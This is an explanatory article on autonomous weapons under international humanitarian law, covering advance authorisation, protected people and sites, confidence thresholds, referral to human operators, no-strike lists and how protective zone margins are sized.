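# Protected people, protected sites and human authorisation in autonomous weapons: exclusions, confidence thresholds and collateral-damage limits

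## How a strike is authorised in advance, and where the limits apply

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, including mines, naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and some munitions that circle over an area in search of vehicles. Many use no artificial intelligence. With all of these weapons, a person gives permission before the weapon finds its target.

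An advance authorisation allows an autonomous weapon to strike anything that meets set conditions. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2026 position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the user does not choose the person or object that triggers the strike, and will probably not know exactly when or where it will happen. The commander therefore has to build any limits into the conditions beforehand. They can bar strikes on whole classes of people and places, set a minimum confidence in identification, cap expected civilian harm, and instruct the weapon to send doubtful cases to a person.

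### From activation to the strike

Once activated, the weapon senses heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radar returns. Software, or a mechanical fuse in a simple mine, compares these readings with a target profile, which is a stored description of the type of object to strike, and the weapon fires if they match. A profile might contain the infrared signature of one type of armoured vehicle, or a radar signature combined with a speed and direction of travel. It does not identify the particular vehicle that the weapon will hit.

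Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy developed to defend its ships against airborne threats, is probably the best-known example. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. The legal scholar Sari (2026) writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the gun searches, detects an object, evaluates the threat, tracks it, fires, and assesses whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input. The crew makes its decision beforehand, when it sets the gun to work on its own, because a missile in its last seconds of flight leaves no time for a person to approve each shot.

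A loitering munition runs a similar cycle over a much larger area and a longer time. The American LOCAAS (Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System) dates from the years after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Pentagon wanted a weapon to hunt mobile missile launchers that fired and then drove off to hide. It could fly out up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles, and destroy anything there whose signature matched an entry in its library of approved targets, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The advance authorisation therefore consisted of the target library, the search area and the flight time.

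LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area grew or the mission lengthened. A data link would have let an operator review the target before the munition struck, but it would have added cost and created a new vulnerability in combat. Any scheme that relies on asking a person has the same drawbacks.

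### Weapons that a person has aimed

Much of the public argument about AI and targeting concerns decision-support systems, which recommend targets or estimate harm but, unlike autonomous weapons, do not themselves apply force. Examples include Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that detects and classifies objects in aerial video and satellite images, and Israel's Habsora, which reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. A person makes at least one decision between the software's output and a strike, though Sari adds that in some cases the software may reduce that decision to a confirmation.

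A missile that a person fires at a chosen target is not an autonomous weapon either, even if it steers itself the whole way. According to CNAS, the difference is that a person chooses the missile's target before activating it, while an autonomous weapon selects its own target after a person activates it.

Weapons are harder to classify when a person chooses a group of targets and the weapon chooses among them. The CBU-105, an air-dropped munition that American forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, releases 40 small projectiles over a cluster of armoured vehicles, and each projectile can select and attack a vehicle. The Pentagon classes such a weapon as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. But the ICRC lists sensor-fused munitions, which include the CBU-105, among weapons that fit its definition of autonomous.

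Diplomats have had to settle the same point in the Group of Governmental Experts, where states discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. The group's draft definition of June 2026, quoted by Sari, covered weapons able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator stepping in. It excluded any system for which the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets themselves. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The agreed definition, quoted by Lundgren and Wood (2026) in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also requires the weapon to be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results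 in loss of life".

The final text kept the exclusion, and on the day of adoption the chair stated the group's understanding of it for the record. According to the automatic transcript that the United Nations published, a specific group is one that the attackers have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and leave the system to choose within it, the definition still covers the system. Three days earlier, in a session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway's delegate had said that a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a given road is a specific group, whereas "enemy vehicles" is a trait. On that reading, the definition excludes a CBU-105 dropped on the convoy but covers a LOCAAS searching its box.

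Individual authorisation is a person's decision to strike one particular target with that target in view. It changes the legal character of an engagement, although the law of armed conflict applies with or without it. Someone who picks one truck has to verify only that truck. Releasing a weapon against a class of trucks makes a person answerable for every strike the weapon might make.

Delegations still disagreed about how recent the person's choice must be. Some wanted the exclusion to apply only where the attackers had also determined the circumstances of the engagement. Israel objected that once people have determined the target, they have already made the critical targeting judgment. Singapore's delegate pointed out that people can anticipate the circumstances of a future attack but cannot determine them, and suggested wording to that effect. The demand that attackers determine the circumstances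 reflects a reasonable worry. If hours pass between a person's choice and the impact, the choice begins to resemble an advance authorisation, because the scene around the target may have changed.

### Three principles of the law

International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, includes the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols. It has no special rules for autonomous weapons, and most of the limits it places on them come from three of its general principles.

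The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Combatants gain protection once they are *hors de combat*, that is, captured, surrendering, or defenceless through wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks and warships meet this test by nature, but a hotel meets it only while troops are lodging there.

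The proportionality rule prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An attack can kill civilians and still be lawful. The judgement depends on a forecast made before the attack, and it compares civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. Both also change with time and place. For example, destroying a radar may give a large advantage on the morning of an air raid but very little a week later.

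Precautions are the practical steps an attacker must take to protect civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances. The ICRC argues that the duty to take precautions may require a commander to use another available weapon if it would allow a person to intervene before the strike.

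Lawyers disagree about when a person must have finished making these judgements. The ICRC holds that the attack begins when the weapon is activated. By then, in its view, the commander must have made sure that any strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. Only strict limits on targets, area and duration can keep the possible strikes few enough for the commander to do this. Sari replies that the duty to verify applies to the actual object the weapon is about to strike, so it cannot end before the weapon has found that object. This is hard to dispute as a description, since a commander cannot verify a truck that nobody has seen yet. Sari's view also gives the weapon's own checks some legal weight, whereas the ICRC holds that technical features are never sufficient precautions by themselves. On either view, the commander has to set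 the limits before launch in practice, because there may be no one able to add them afterwards.

### Four questions for each candidate

The limits amount to four questions about each object that matches the target profile: is it in an excluded category, is it in an excluded place, is the identification certain enough, and is the expected civilian harm under the limit? Depending on the answers, the weapon strikes, holds fire, or refers the case to a person for individual authorisation and withholds fire in the meantime.

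```
# The candidate has already matched the target profile.

if in_excluded_category(candidate) == YES:    return HOLD_FIRE
if in_excluded_place(candidate) == YES:       return HOLD_FIRE
if either answer is UNSURE:                   return REFER
if confidence(candidate) < minimum:           return REFER
if expected_civilian_harm is UNKNOWN:         return REFER
if expected_civilian_harm > limit:            return REFER
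return STRIKE

# If no person answers a referral in time: HOLD_FIRE.
```

The exclusions come first so that neither a high confidence score nor a valuable target can outweigh them. If one applies, the weapon may not act on its advance authorisation, whatever the other checks would have shown. A person who learns of the case by other means may still examine it and decide. Certainty and civilian harm are matters of degree, so somebody has to set a limit for each, and a case on the wrong side of either limit goes to a person who can examine it more closely.

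The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012, already contains a version of the last two outputs. If a weapon cannot complete its engagements within the time its operators intended, it must "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input before continuing the engagement", as CNAS quotes the directive.

Suppose a commander releases a loitering munition over a stretch of front for ninety minutes, with a target profile for one model of enemy army truck, a minimum confidence of 0.95 and a limit of zero estimated civilian casualties (the figures are invented). The munition finds such a truck on an open track outside every mapped exclusion zone, and the munition's camera shows no red cross or other protective emblem. The recognition software returns a score of 0.97 and the harm estimate is zero, so the munition strikes.

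Small changes to the scene change what the munition does. If the truck has pulled into a hospital yard, the munition holds fire, even though the score is still 0.97. If branches cover half the truck and the score drops to 0.82, it refers the case to a human. It does the same if a bus has stopped alongside and the harm estimate rises above zero. If the enemy is jamming the radio link, it holds fire in both of those cases instead.

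The sequence can also go wrong without any component failing. Suppose the truck on the open track carries soldiers who have decided to surrender, or villagers who have taken it to flee. It matches the profile, shows no emblem, is outside every excluded zone and scores 0.97. Unless the sensors can detect who is inside and what they are doing, the checks give the same results as before and the munition strikes.

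A target profile for civilian vehicle models would be worse. The ICRC gives the example of utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, where a weapon set to target them could easily fire on similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A civilian vehicle requisitioned to carry troops to the front is a military objective only while it does so, and its shape does not change when that use begins or ends.

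### Present practice and where it is heading

So far armed forces have mostly avoided these difficulties by choosing where they use such weapons. According to the ICRC, autonomous weapons typically attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. Most operate where there are no civilians, or where barriers and similar measures keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can step in. Mines are the main exception, because armies laid them far more freely. The harm to civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

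The ICRC wants a treaty that would turn this practice into law, so it has a reason to stress how restrained the practice already is. But Sari, who disagrees with the ICRC on the legal question, describes current use in much the same way, and CNAS, which is far more favourable to the technology, writes that the United States has pursued autonomous weapons only for "rigidly prescribed situations". One of CNAS's examples is CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine of 1979 that listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. No civilian objects operated at that depth, so the designers had in effect answered the questions about categories and places before anyone laid the mine, leaving only identification to the machine.

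That restraint is now loosening. The ICRC points to the rapid integration of AI into targeting, work on swarms, and the use of autonomy against more kinds of target and in more situations, including in offensive weapons such as loitering munitions. Sari expects machine learning to widen the use of autonomous targeting in the same way, because it can recognise targets in more changeable surroundings. CNAS saw a benefit in better recognition. It cited an analysis of operations in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces to misidentification, mostly by human operators.

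Better recognition would help mainly with the third question. It would not show who is in the house behind the truck, or whether the driver has just raised his hands. The Pentagon judged LOCAAS too risky even though its targets were missile launchers, which few civilian vehicles resemble. A munition searching for trucks on the edge of a town would have to resolve all four questions in flight, and civilians drive trucks too.

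## Why some people and places are kept out of advance authorisation

A categorical exclusion bars a weapon from attacking a class of people or places under advance authorisation, however high the confidence score or the military value. Most exclusions are based on bans that armies must already obey. No one may attack a civilian, a medic or a working hospital with any weapon, so a commander could not lawfully authorise such a strike in advance even without an exclusion.

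But nearly all of these bans have exceptions. A civilian who joins the fighting becomes a lawful target for as long as he fights, and a hospital that soldiers use as a firing position may eventually become one too. A categorical exclusion repeats the ban and also lets only a person decide that an exception applies.

The camera on a loitering munition might pick out a man digging beside a road at night. The law allows an attack on him if he is a civilian burying a mine for the enemy, but only while he is doing it, and forbids one if he is mending a water pipe. An exclusion for civilians bars the munition from striking him on its own in either case. The decision is left to an operator who watches the video and can find out whether the water company has a crew out that night. The army gives up some lawful strikes so that no machine has to judge what the man is doing.

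### The protected classes and what ends their protection

Most of the rules come from the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined, and the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, although they accept some of its rules as customary law. *Article 19* (1949) of the Fourth Geneva Convention covers civilian hospitals. A separate treaty from 1954 covers monuments, museums, archives and other cultural property, and the *Second Protocol to the Hague Convention of 1954* (1999) specifies who may decide to attack such property.

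| Protected class | Treaty article | What ends the protection | Who decides, and by what steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | Additional Protocol I, arts. 50 and 51 | Taking a direct part in hostilities, for as long as it lasts | Those who plan or decide on the attack. In doubt, they must presume the person is a civilian |
| Journalists | Additional Protocol I, art. 79 | Action that adversely affects their status as civilians | As for other civilians |
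| Medical and religious personnel | Geneva Convention I, arts. 24 and 25 | By custom, acts harmful to the enemy outside their duties | The attacker. The articles name no rank |
| People *hors de combat* | Additional Protocol I, art. 41 | A hostile act or an attempt to escape | The attacker, who must act on what he recognises or should recognise |
| Hospitals and other medical units | Geneva Convention I, art. 21; Geneva Convention IV, art. 19; Additional Protocol I, art. 13 | Use for acts harmful to the enemy, outside their humanitarian function | The attacker, but only after a warning that has gone unheeded |
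| Cultural property | Second Protocol, art. 6 | Its function has made it a military objective, and no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage | A commander of a battalion or larger force, or of a smaller one if circumstances leave no choice. A warning when circumstances permit |
| Cultural property under enhanced protection | Second Protocol, art. 13 | Its use has made it a military objective, and an attack is the only feasible way to end that use | The highest operational level of command, after a warning and reasonable time to comply, except in immediate self-defence |
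| Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations | Additional Protocol I, art. 56 | Regular, significant and direct support of military operations that only an attack can feasibly end | The attacker. The article names no rank |

Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities can depend on his reason for acting. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base, which would look the same from the air whatever his motive. If he is taking them to help the other side, he is participating directly in hostilities and loses his protection until he stops, but he keeps it if he wants them for personal gain.

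Under Article 79, journalists on dangerous assignments have the same protection as other civilians and lose it only in the same way. An accredited war correspondent who travels with an army is still a civilian, although the army truck he rides in may be a lawful target.

Full-time medics and military chaplains are protected in all circumstances as long as they keep to their duties. A soldier with extra training as a stretcher-bearer is protected only while doing that work, and is an ordinary combatant the rest of the time.

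The rule on people *hors de combat* protects anyone an attacker recognises, or "should" recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. The word "should" makes it hard for a commander to argue that his weapon had no sensor that could detect a surrender, because he chose the weapon.

Article 42 of the same treaty forbids attacking a person while he is parachuting from an aircraft in distress. If he lands in enemy territory, the enemy must give him a chance to surrender before attacking him, unless he is plainly engaging in a hostile act. The article does not protect airborne troops. A camera image of a person under a parachute cannot establish which rule applies without information about what happened to the aircraft.

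### Warnings, deadlines and rank

Under Article 13 of Additional Protocol I, a civilian medical unit that is misused, such as a hospital, may lose its protection "only after a warning has been given" and gone unheeded. The warning must set a reasonable time limit whenever that is appropriate. Only the time limit depends on what is appropriate, so the text leaves little room for an attack without any warning. The Geneva Conventions have the same rule for military medical units and for civilian hospitals.

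The treaty also lists things that do not count as harmful acts. Staff may carry light individual weapons to defend themselves and their patients, and sentries or an escort may guard the building. Rifles taken from the wounded may be in a storeroom, and enemy soldiers may be inside for treatment. A munition circling over a hospital could therefore detect armed men at the gate, soldiers going in and weapons stacked in the yard, and the hospital would still have its full protection.

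These articles do not explicitly require a person to give the warning or judge the response. Machines could handle some of the steps: a drone could broadcast the warning, and a headquarters could signal to a munition that the deadline had passed. But someone has to conclude that the harmful acts took place and were not part of the hospital's ordinary work, set a realistic deadline for the staff to stop them, and then find out whether they did. The hospital's director might respond to the warning, for example, by telephoning to say that the gunmen left an hour ago. An advance authorisation to strike "misused hospitals" would skip this exchange, because the weapon would detect the misuse and attack in the same flight.

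The law requires an effective advance warning before any attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. The ICRC says that if an autonomous weapon would make a warning impossible, the commander may have to use another available weapon that allows one. The exception does not cover a difficulty created by the commander's own choice of weapon.

Under Article 6 of the *Second Protocol to the Hague Convention of 1954*, only the commander of a force "the equivalent of a battalion in size or larger" may invoke military necessity to attack cultural property. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers. A more junior officer may decide if circumstances do not permit otherwise, but the decision must still be made by an officer.

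The article's tense also requires that the property has already "been made" into a military objective by its function, and the permission to attack lasts only as long as that remains so. A battalion commander could hardly satisfy this with a standing order to strike any church tower that turns out to hold a sniper, because he would be invoking necessity for buildings that were still only churches when he signed the order.

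Enhanced protection covers sites on an international list of heritage of the greatest importance for humanity. Before an attack on such a site, Article 13 requires an order from the highest operational level of command, a warning to the opposing forces and a reasonable time for them to stop misusing the site. Commanders may skip these steps only when immediate self-defence does not allow them. A committee of states can also suspend or cancel a site's listing. A senior commander's order to attack one named monument is an individual authorisation, whatever weapon carries it out.

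Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations have a different kind of protection because of what an attack would release. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking them, even when they are military objectives, if the attack may cause severe civilian losses through flooding or radiation. A nuclear power station loses this protection only if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. For a dam or dyke, the military use must also go beyond its normal function.

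The article does not specify who decides. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declined to promise absolute protection for such installations, but declared that it would attack them directly only on authorisation at a high level of command.

The tests for cultural property and for dams also both require the attacker to establish that no other feasible means would work. No munition could assess this from its own sensors, because the answer depends on what else the force has available, such as infantry who could clear a tower or engineers who could cut a power line ten kilometres from a reactor.

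### The argument from changing status

Warnings and ranks account for only some of the exclusions. The rules on civilians and on wounded or surrendering soldiers contain no such procedure, and the case for keeping these people out of advance authorisation rests on an argument about time and knowledge. The ICRC is its best-known proponent. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Legal status can change within seconds.
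2. At activation, the user does not know whom or what the weapon will strike.
3. A general target profile cannot carry the context that determines status.
4. Therefore nobody should authorise strikes on such targets in advance.

A person's status can change in seconds. A soldier who is a lawful target may no longer be attacked once he drops his rifle or loses consciousness. Places usually change status more slowly. A hospital cannot lose its protection in seconds, because the attacker must first give a warning, and a dam does not start regularly supporting military operations overnight.

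If a weapon does not detect that a soldier has stopped fighting, it kills someone the law protects. Failing to detect that a civilian has started fighting is less serious, because the weapon holds fire and the army only misses a lawful strike. The possibility that a person's status will change is therefore a weak reason for excluding civilians, but a much stronger reason for not sending autonomous weapons against enemy soldiers. The ICRC draws that conclusion and wants a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people.

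Every weapon involves some delay between the decision to use it and the impact. A rifleman may fire a fraction of a second before his target's hands go up, and no one blames him for it. With a loitering munition, the delay between the commander's decision and the strike can be an hour or more, and in that time the enemy soldiers in the search area may have fought, been wounded and tried to surrender.

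The user's ignorance follows from the definition of an autonomous weapon, but a commander can reduce it by narrowing the area, shortening the flight and choosing a place where he has good intelligence. He may then know that everyone in a certain trench is an enemy soldier, but he still does not know which of them a shell has just wounded. Knowing that people belong to the enemy's forces is therefore not enough to establish who is still in the fight.

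The most disputed premise concerns whether a target profile can capture context. The ICRC argues that a person's status depends on conduct, intent and causes, which cannot be reduced to numerical values in a profile. It describes the possible combinations of human movement and behaviour in war as infinite. A soldier laying down a weapon to surrender and one about to raise it to fire may produce similar sensor readings.

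The premise holds for a simple profile, such as a heat signature combined with a speed. It is less certain for a system that has learned from many hours of video. Some context is visible, such as a burning aircraft above a parachutist or a stretcher between two men, but some is hidden even from a human observer, such as what the thief means to do with the weapons. The legal scholar Diego Mauri, whom Sari cites, objects that the argument from context "proves too much" and is basically a technological objection that progress in machine learning may overcome. He is right that nobody has proved the task impossible, but those who want to authorise such strikes need a system that performs it reliably, not just the possibility of one.

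Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion on their own, because armies routinely act on incomplete information and the law requires them only to do what is feasible. The conclusion also depends on Additional Protocol I, which requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. A commander who sends out a weapon that cannot resolve that doubt has no basis for setting aside the presumption of civilian status in advance.

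Excluding protected people and places has a military disadvantage, which an enemy may try to increase by putting gunners in an ambulance or rocket crews beside a hospital. Additional Protocol I already prohibits much of this. It forbids armies to use medical units to shield military objectives, or to kill, injure or capture an enemy by feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status. An exclusion does not give the gunners immunity, since a person can still examine the case and authorise a strike where the law allows one. The disadvantage mainly affects operations in which no person can be reached to make that decision.

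### When the legal judgement has to be complete

The ICRC and Sari disagree about when the legal assessments must be complete, which affects how permanent these exclusions should be. The ICRC wants the assessments complete at activation because, in its view, only humans may make them, and no human takes part in selecting the target after that. It finds support in the treaty rules on landmines, some of which apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

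Sari bases his reply on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which refers to "the objectives to be attacked". He takes this to mean the actual people or objects that the force will hit. He points out that a commander can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether a sensor has just detected a rocket launcher or a lorry. He divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding how the law classifies the target, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that was classified, which cannot be done until the weapon has found something.

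Court judgments and military manuals give this reading good support. In the *Strugar* case, which concerned the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. It did not accept a general claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state that placing a person or object on an approved target list does not fulfil the duty to verify. The attacker has to keep reassessing until the attack.

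Sari uses two Israeli weapons to show how people and machines might divide the work of targeting. The Harpy is a loitering munition that searches an area for enemy air-defence radars. Before launch, people decide that such radars are military objectives, load a library of their signals and set the certainty required for a match. The munition then compares any signal it detects with the library and dives on the source if they match. It aborts if the radar stops transmitting. The signal it checks is also what makes the object a target, so little is left to judge after a correct match.

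The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with image recognition, and a pilot normally assigns its target. Sari imagines a version that searches an area by itself for several kinds of target, such as mobile air defences and self-propelled guns, and ranks what it finds. Such a weapon would classify objects by learned visual features, which are only proxies for the features that matter in law. Its reliability would depend on how closely the proxies match them. The same reasoning applies to people, although Sari does not extend it to them. No signal marks a person as a fighter in the way that a radar emission marks an air-defence site, so a weapon that targets people would depend entirely on proxies.

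Sari then argues that if only humans may make legal assessments, and part of verification cannot happen until the machine has found its target, no autonomous weapon could ever comply with the law. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that result, but the ICRC would still permit such weapons against some military objects. Sari concludes that the ICRC must therefore give up its claim that no one may delegate a legal assessment to a machine.

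The ICRC's proposal partly avoids this problem. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack only targets whose legal classification is likely to stay the same between activation and strike, which in practice means objects that are military by nature. For a warship or a radar, the human judgement about the class settles nearly all of the legal question, and the machine only has to recognise the object. Recognition is still part of verification under the wording of Article 57, as Sari could point out, but it is a small and mostly technical task, and the ICRC already allows machines to do technical work.

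The two positions are also closer on continuing duties than they appear. The ICRC itself holds that information must be kept current up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, and that instructions issued beforehand are never sufficient precautions on their own. For the same reason, it wants human users to be able to monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time.

On the ICRC's view, the exclusion of protected people is permanent, because even with better software a machine could not lawfully judge a person's status. On Sari's view, it is provisional. He sees no rule that reserves verification to humans in every case, and would allow complete delegation if the system could verify targets above the required threshold and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm. Until then, he accepts that where people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than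 a machine can, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal.

Sari's argument does not apply to the rules on cultural property, because it relies on Article 57 not specifying who must carry out each step of verification. The *Second Protocol to the Hague Convention of 1954* requires an officer whose command is of a stated size, and no improvement in recognition would satisfy that requirement. The warning rule for hospitals falls between the two, since it prescribes the steps but not who must take them.

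### The comparison with human soldiers

Supporters of autonomous weapons often reply that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), the American military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that such weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that the legality of each should depend on how commanders use it. They pointed out that human judgement in the heat of battle can be less reliable than technical indicators. Emotion, which critics value as a restraint, has also driven soldiers to atrocities.

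The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller took this further in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argued that critics imagine a person who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and does what he has decided to do, whereas psychological research describes soldiers whose biases, fear, exhaustion and group loyalty distort what they see and how they act. If the purpose of the law is to protect civilians, a machine that made fewer mistakes would serve that purpose better, even if it did not understand what it was doing. Other supporters of autonomous weapons add that a machine has no life to lose, so it can wait where a frightened soldier would shoot.

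The point about human error is well founded. The ICRC accepts that people already find it complex to decide who is a civilian, and American misidentifications in Afghanistan suggest that they often get it wrong. Any defence of exclusions is therefore weak if it assumes that soldiers are careful and well informed.

However, Heller, Schmitt and Thurnher make legal arguments and did not run trials in which soldiers and machines judged the same people. A system might also recognise tank models better than any gunner but be much worse at noticing that a crew has surrendered, and a good overall average would hide that difference between tasks. Anyone who accepts the comparison should therefore make it separately for each class of target, and might authorise machines against vehicles while still excluding people.

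The machine's judgement should often be compared with that of a person who has the machine's help, rather than that of a soldier working alone. When a munition refers a doubtful case, the person who decides can have its images, its confidence score and whatever else headquarters knows, and need not be in danger. The machine might still do better when a decision must be made in seconds or when tired operators approve whatever appears on the screen.

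A flaw in shared software can also repeat the same mistake in every munition that carries it, whereas one soldier's panic affects the people in front of him. The ICRC sees a particular danger when armies use anti-personnel systems in swarms or on a large scale and the weapons cannot recognise surrender or incapacity. These weapons could strike one soldier after another who was already out of the fight and leave no survivors, which, depending on the circumstances, could breach the separate ban on conducting hostilities without taking prisoners. An enemy can also study a machine's weaknesses and use them to deceive it, so peacetime tests may overstate how well it will perform in combat.

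Some critics would object even to a machine that outperformed soldiers in every respect. Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that the law requires an attacker to exercise discretion, which an automated system cannot do. The philosopher Sadjad Soltanzadeh, whom Sari also cites, holds that handing a machine the obligation to respect legal norms is logically impossible, however capable the machine. Sari replies that the legal test is whether the machine performs the task to the standard required of people.

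This last dispute is about the purpose of the rules of war, and test results cannot settle it. If the rules exist only to reduce wrongful deaths, the task should go to whichever performs better, human or machine, and exclusions should shrink as machines improve. If the rules also guarantee that another person has considered the case of anyone under attack, the exclusion of people has to stay. Most of the treaty articles fit either reading. Article 13 of the Second Protocol fits the second more easily, because it requires an order from the highest operational level of command, whose officers may be far from the site and have a less clear view of it than a soldier or sensor at the gate.

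## Protected sites: no-strike lists, mapped zones and the software that enforces them

Because buildings do not move, armed forces can record the protected ones before an operation begins. They keep the locations on a no-strike list, a register of places and objects they may not attack, usually because the law protects them. Planners check a proposed target against the list before they approve a strike. An autonomous weapon finds its targets after launch, so it has to carry the relevant part of the list.

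### From a hospital to an entry on the list

The American procedure appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that binds all US forces. Suppose an aid organisation opens a hospital in a town where those forces are about to operate. Its staff, a diplomat or an allied unit can report the location to the regional command, by telephone, fax or email if necessary. Someone with access then nominates the hospital in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the military's central register of sites. An intelligence office responsible for that type of site checks and approves the nomination. The regional commander approves the whole no-strike list and should appoint one coordinator to manage it.

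An entry on a no-strike list contains at least a country code, an identification number, a category code (43410 for hospitals), the name, the coordinates and the method used to derive them. A good nomination also gives the outline of the grounds, the number of staff and their working hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same accuracy for protected sites as for targets, and warn that coordinates from coarser satellite images are not good enough for automated tools. If a site is at risk, a command may list it before anyone has verified it. This is sensible because losing a possible strike to a mistaken entry is less harmful than destroying a town's hospital, which may happen if it is missing from the list.

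The most sensitive category on a no-strike list includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, refugee camps and dams. A second category covers homes, markets, power stations and similar sites. The list is partly a policy document. It can include places only because destroying them would damage relations with allies, and a command can leave off a site that also serves a military purpose. A site's absence from the list therefore does not mean that attacking it is lawful.

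When a listed site becomes a lawful target, the command keeps the site's civilian record and adds a second one with a "hostile" category code. It then moves the site from the no-strike list to a target list and logs the time and the reason. Normally only the regional commander or a delegate may make this change, and a hospital must first receive a warning. Troops taking fire from a site do not have to wait for the paperwork, and neither does a commander who has confirmed military use and must act quickly.

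If the site shows no sign of returning to civilian use after twelve months, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commands to have the civilian record deleted and keep only the military one. Intelligence staff should keep reviewing the deleted record, because otherwise a clinic that reopens in the fourteenth month would have no civilian record to mark it as protected.

Commands distribute the list through the database, or by web page or email to allies who cannot log in. Headquarters can display the entries as an overlay on their digital maps, but the instruction describes no steps beyond that. To supply an autonomous weapon, someone would have to extract the entries for the search area, turn each outline into a zone, and load the zones before launch. The loaded copy would be out of date as soon as the database changed, unless the weapon could receive updates in flight.

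### Restricted targets

A restricted target is a valid military target on which a commander has placed limits. For example, forces might be allowed to hit an ammunition depot near a town only with a small warhead, or might have to leave a radio mast alone for a week because intelligence officers are listening to its traffic. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require a separate list of such targets that records each restriction, the reason for it, the command that requested it and the person who can approve a strike. NATO planners likewise keep a joint target list, a restricted target list and a no-strike list, as Sari describes.

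Software has to treat no-strike entries and restrictions differently. A no-strike entry becomes a zone in which the weapon holds fire. A restriction sets a condition for a strike, and the weapon can check only some conditions by itself. It can detect whether it is dark or which warhead it carries, but if the restriction requires a general's approval of the target, the weapon has to refer the case to a human. If programmers merged the two lists, the software would either rule out ever striking a restricted depot or allow strikes on a protected hospital under certain conditions.

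NATO allies have disagreed about which legal rule requires care with targets near a listed site. NATO's joint targeting doctrine (2016) called for particular care with these targets in a paragraph on distinguishing military objectives from civilians. The United States entered a reservation because it holds that the duty to limit incidental harm comes from proportionality. On the American view, a strike beside a hospital requires weighing harm against military advantage. A no-strike zone with a margin around the hospital leaves that weighing to people rather than the weapon.

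### How wide to draw the zone

A zone that stopped at the hospital wall would let a weapon strike a truck parked against it. The margin has to cover the reach of the warhead and the possible errors in position. One simple rule adds the effects radius to a multiple of the combined map and navigation error. With invented figures of 60 metres for the effects radius, 10 metres for the map error, 15 metres for the navigation error and a multiple of three:

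```
combined error = √(10² + 15²)  ≈  18 m
margin         = 60 + 3 × 18   ≈ 114 m
```

The effects radius is the distance at which the danger from the warhead falls to a level the army accepts. In the first stages of the American method, that level is a less than 10% chance that a person standing in the open is seriously wounded, so people just outside the radius are still at some risk. The map error is how far the recorded outline may lie from the real building, and the navigation error is how far the weapon may be from its calculated position.

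Squaring the errors before adding them assumes that they are independent and so rarely reach their worst in the same direction at once. If both come from the same faulty survey, they should be added without squaring, which gives 25 metres and a margin of 135 metres. The combined figure is multiplied by three as a precaution. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the figures are standard deviations along each axis, about 99% of position errors fall within three times the combined figure.

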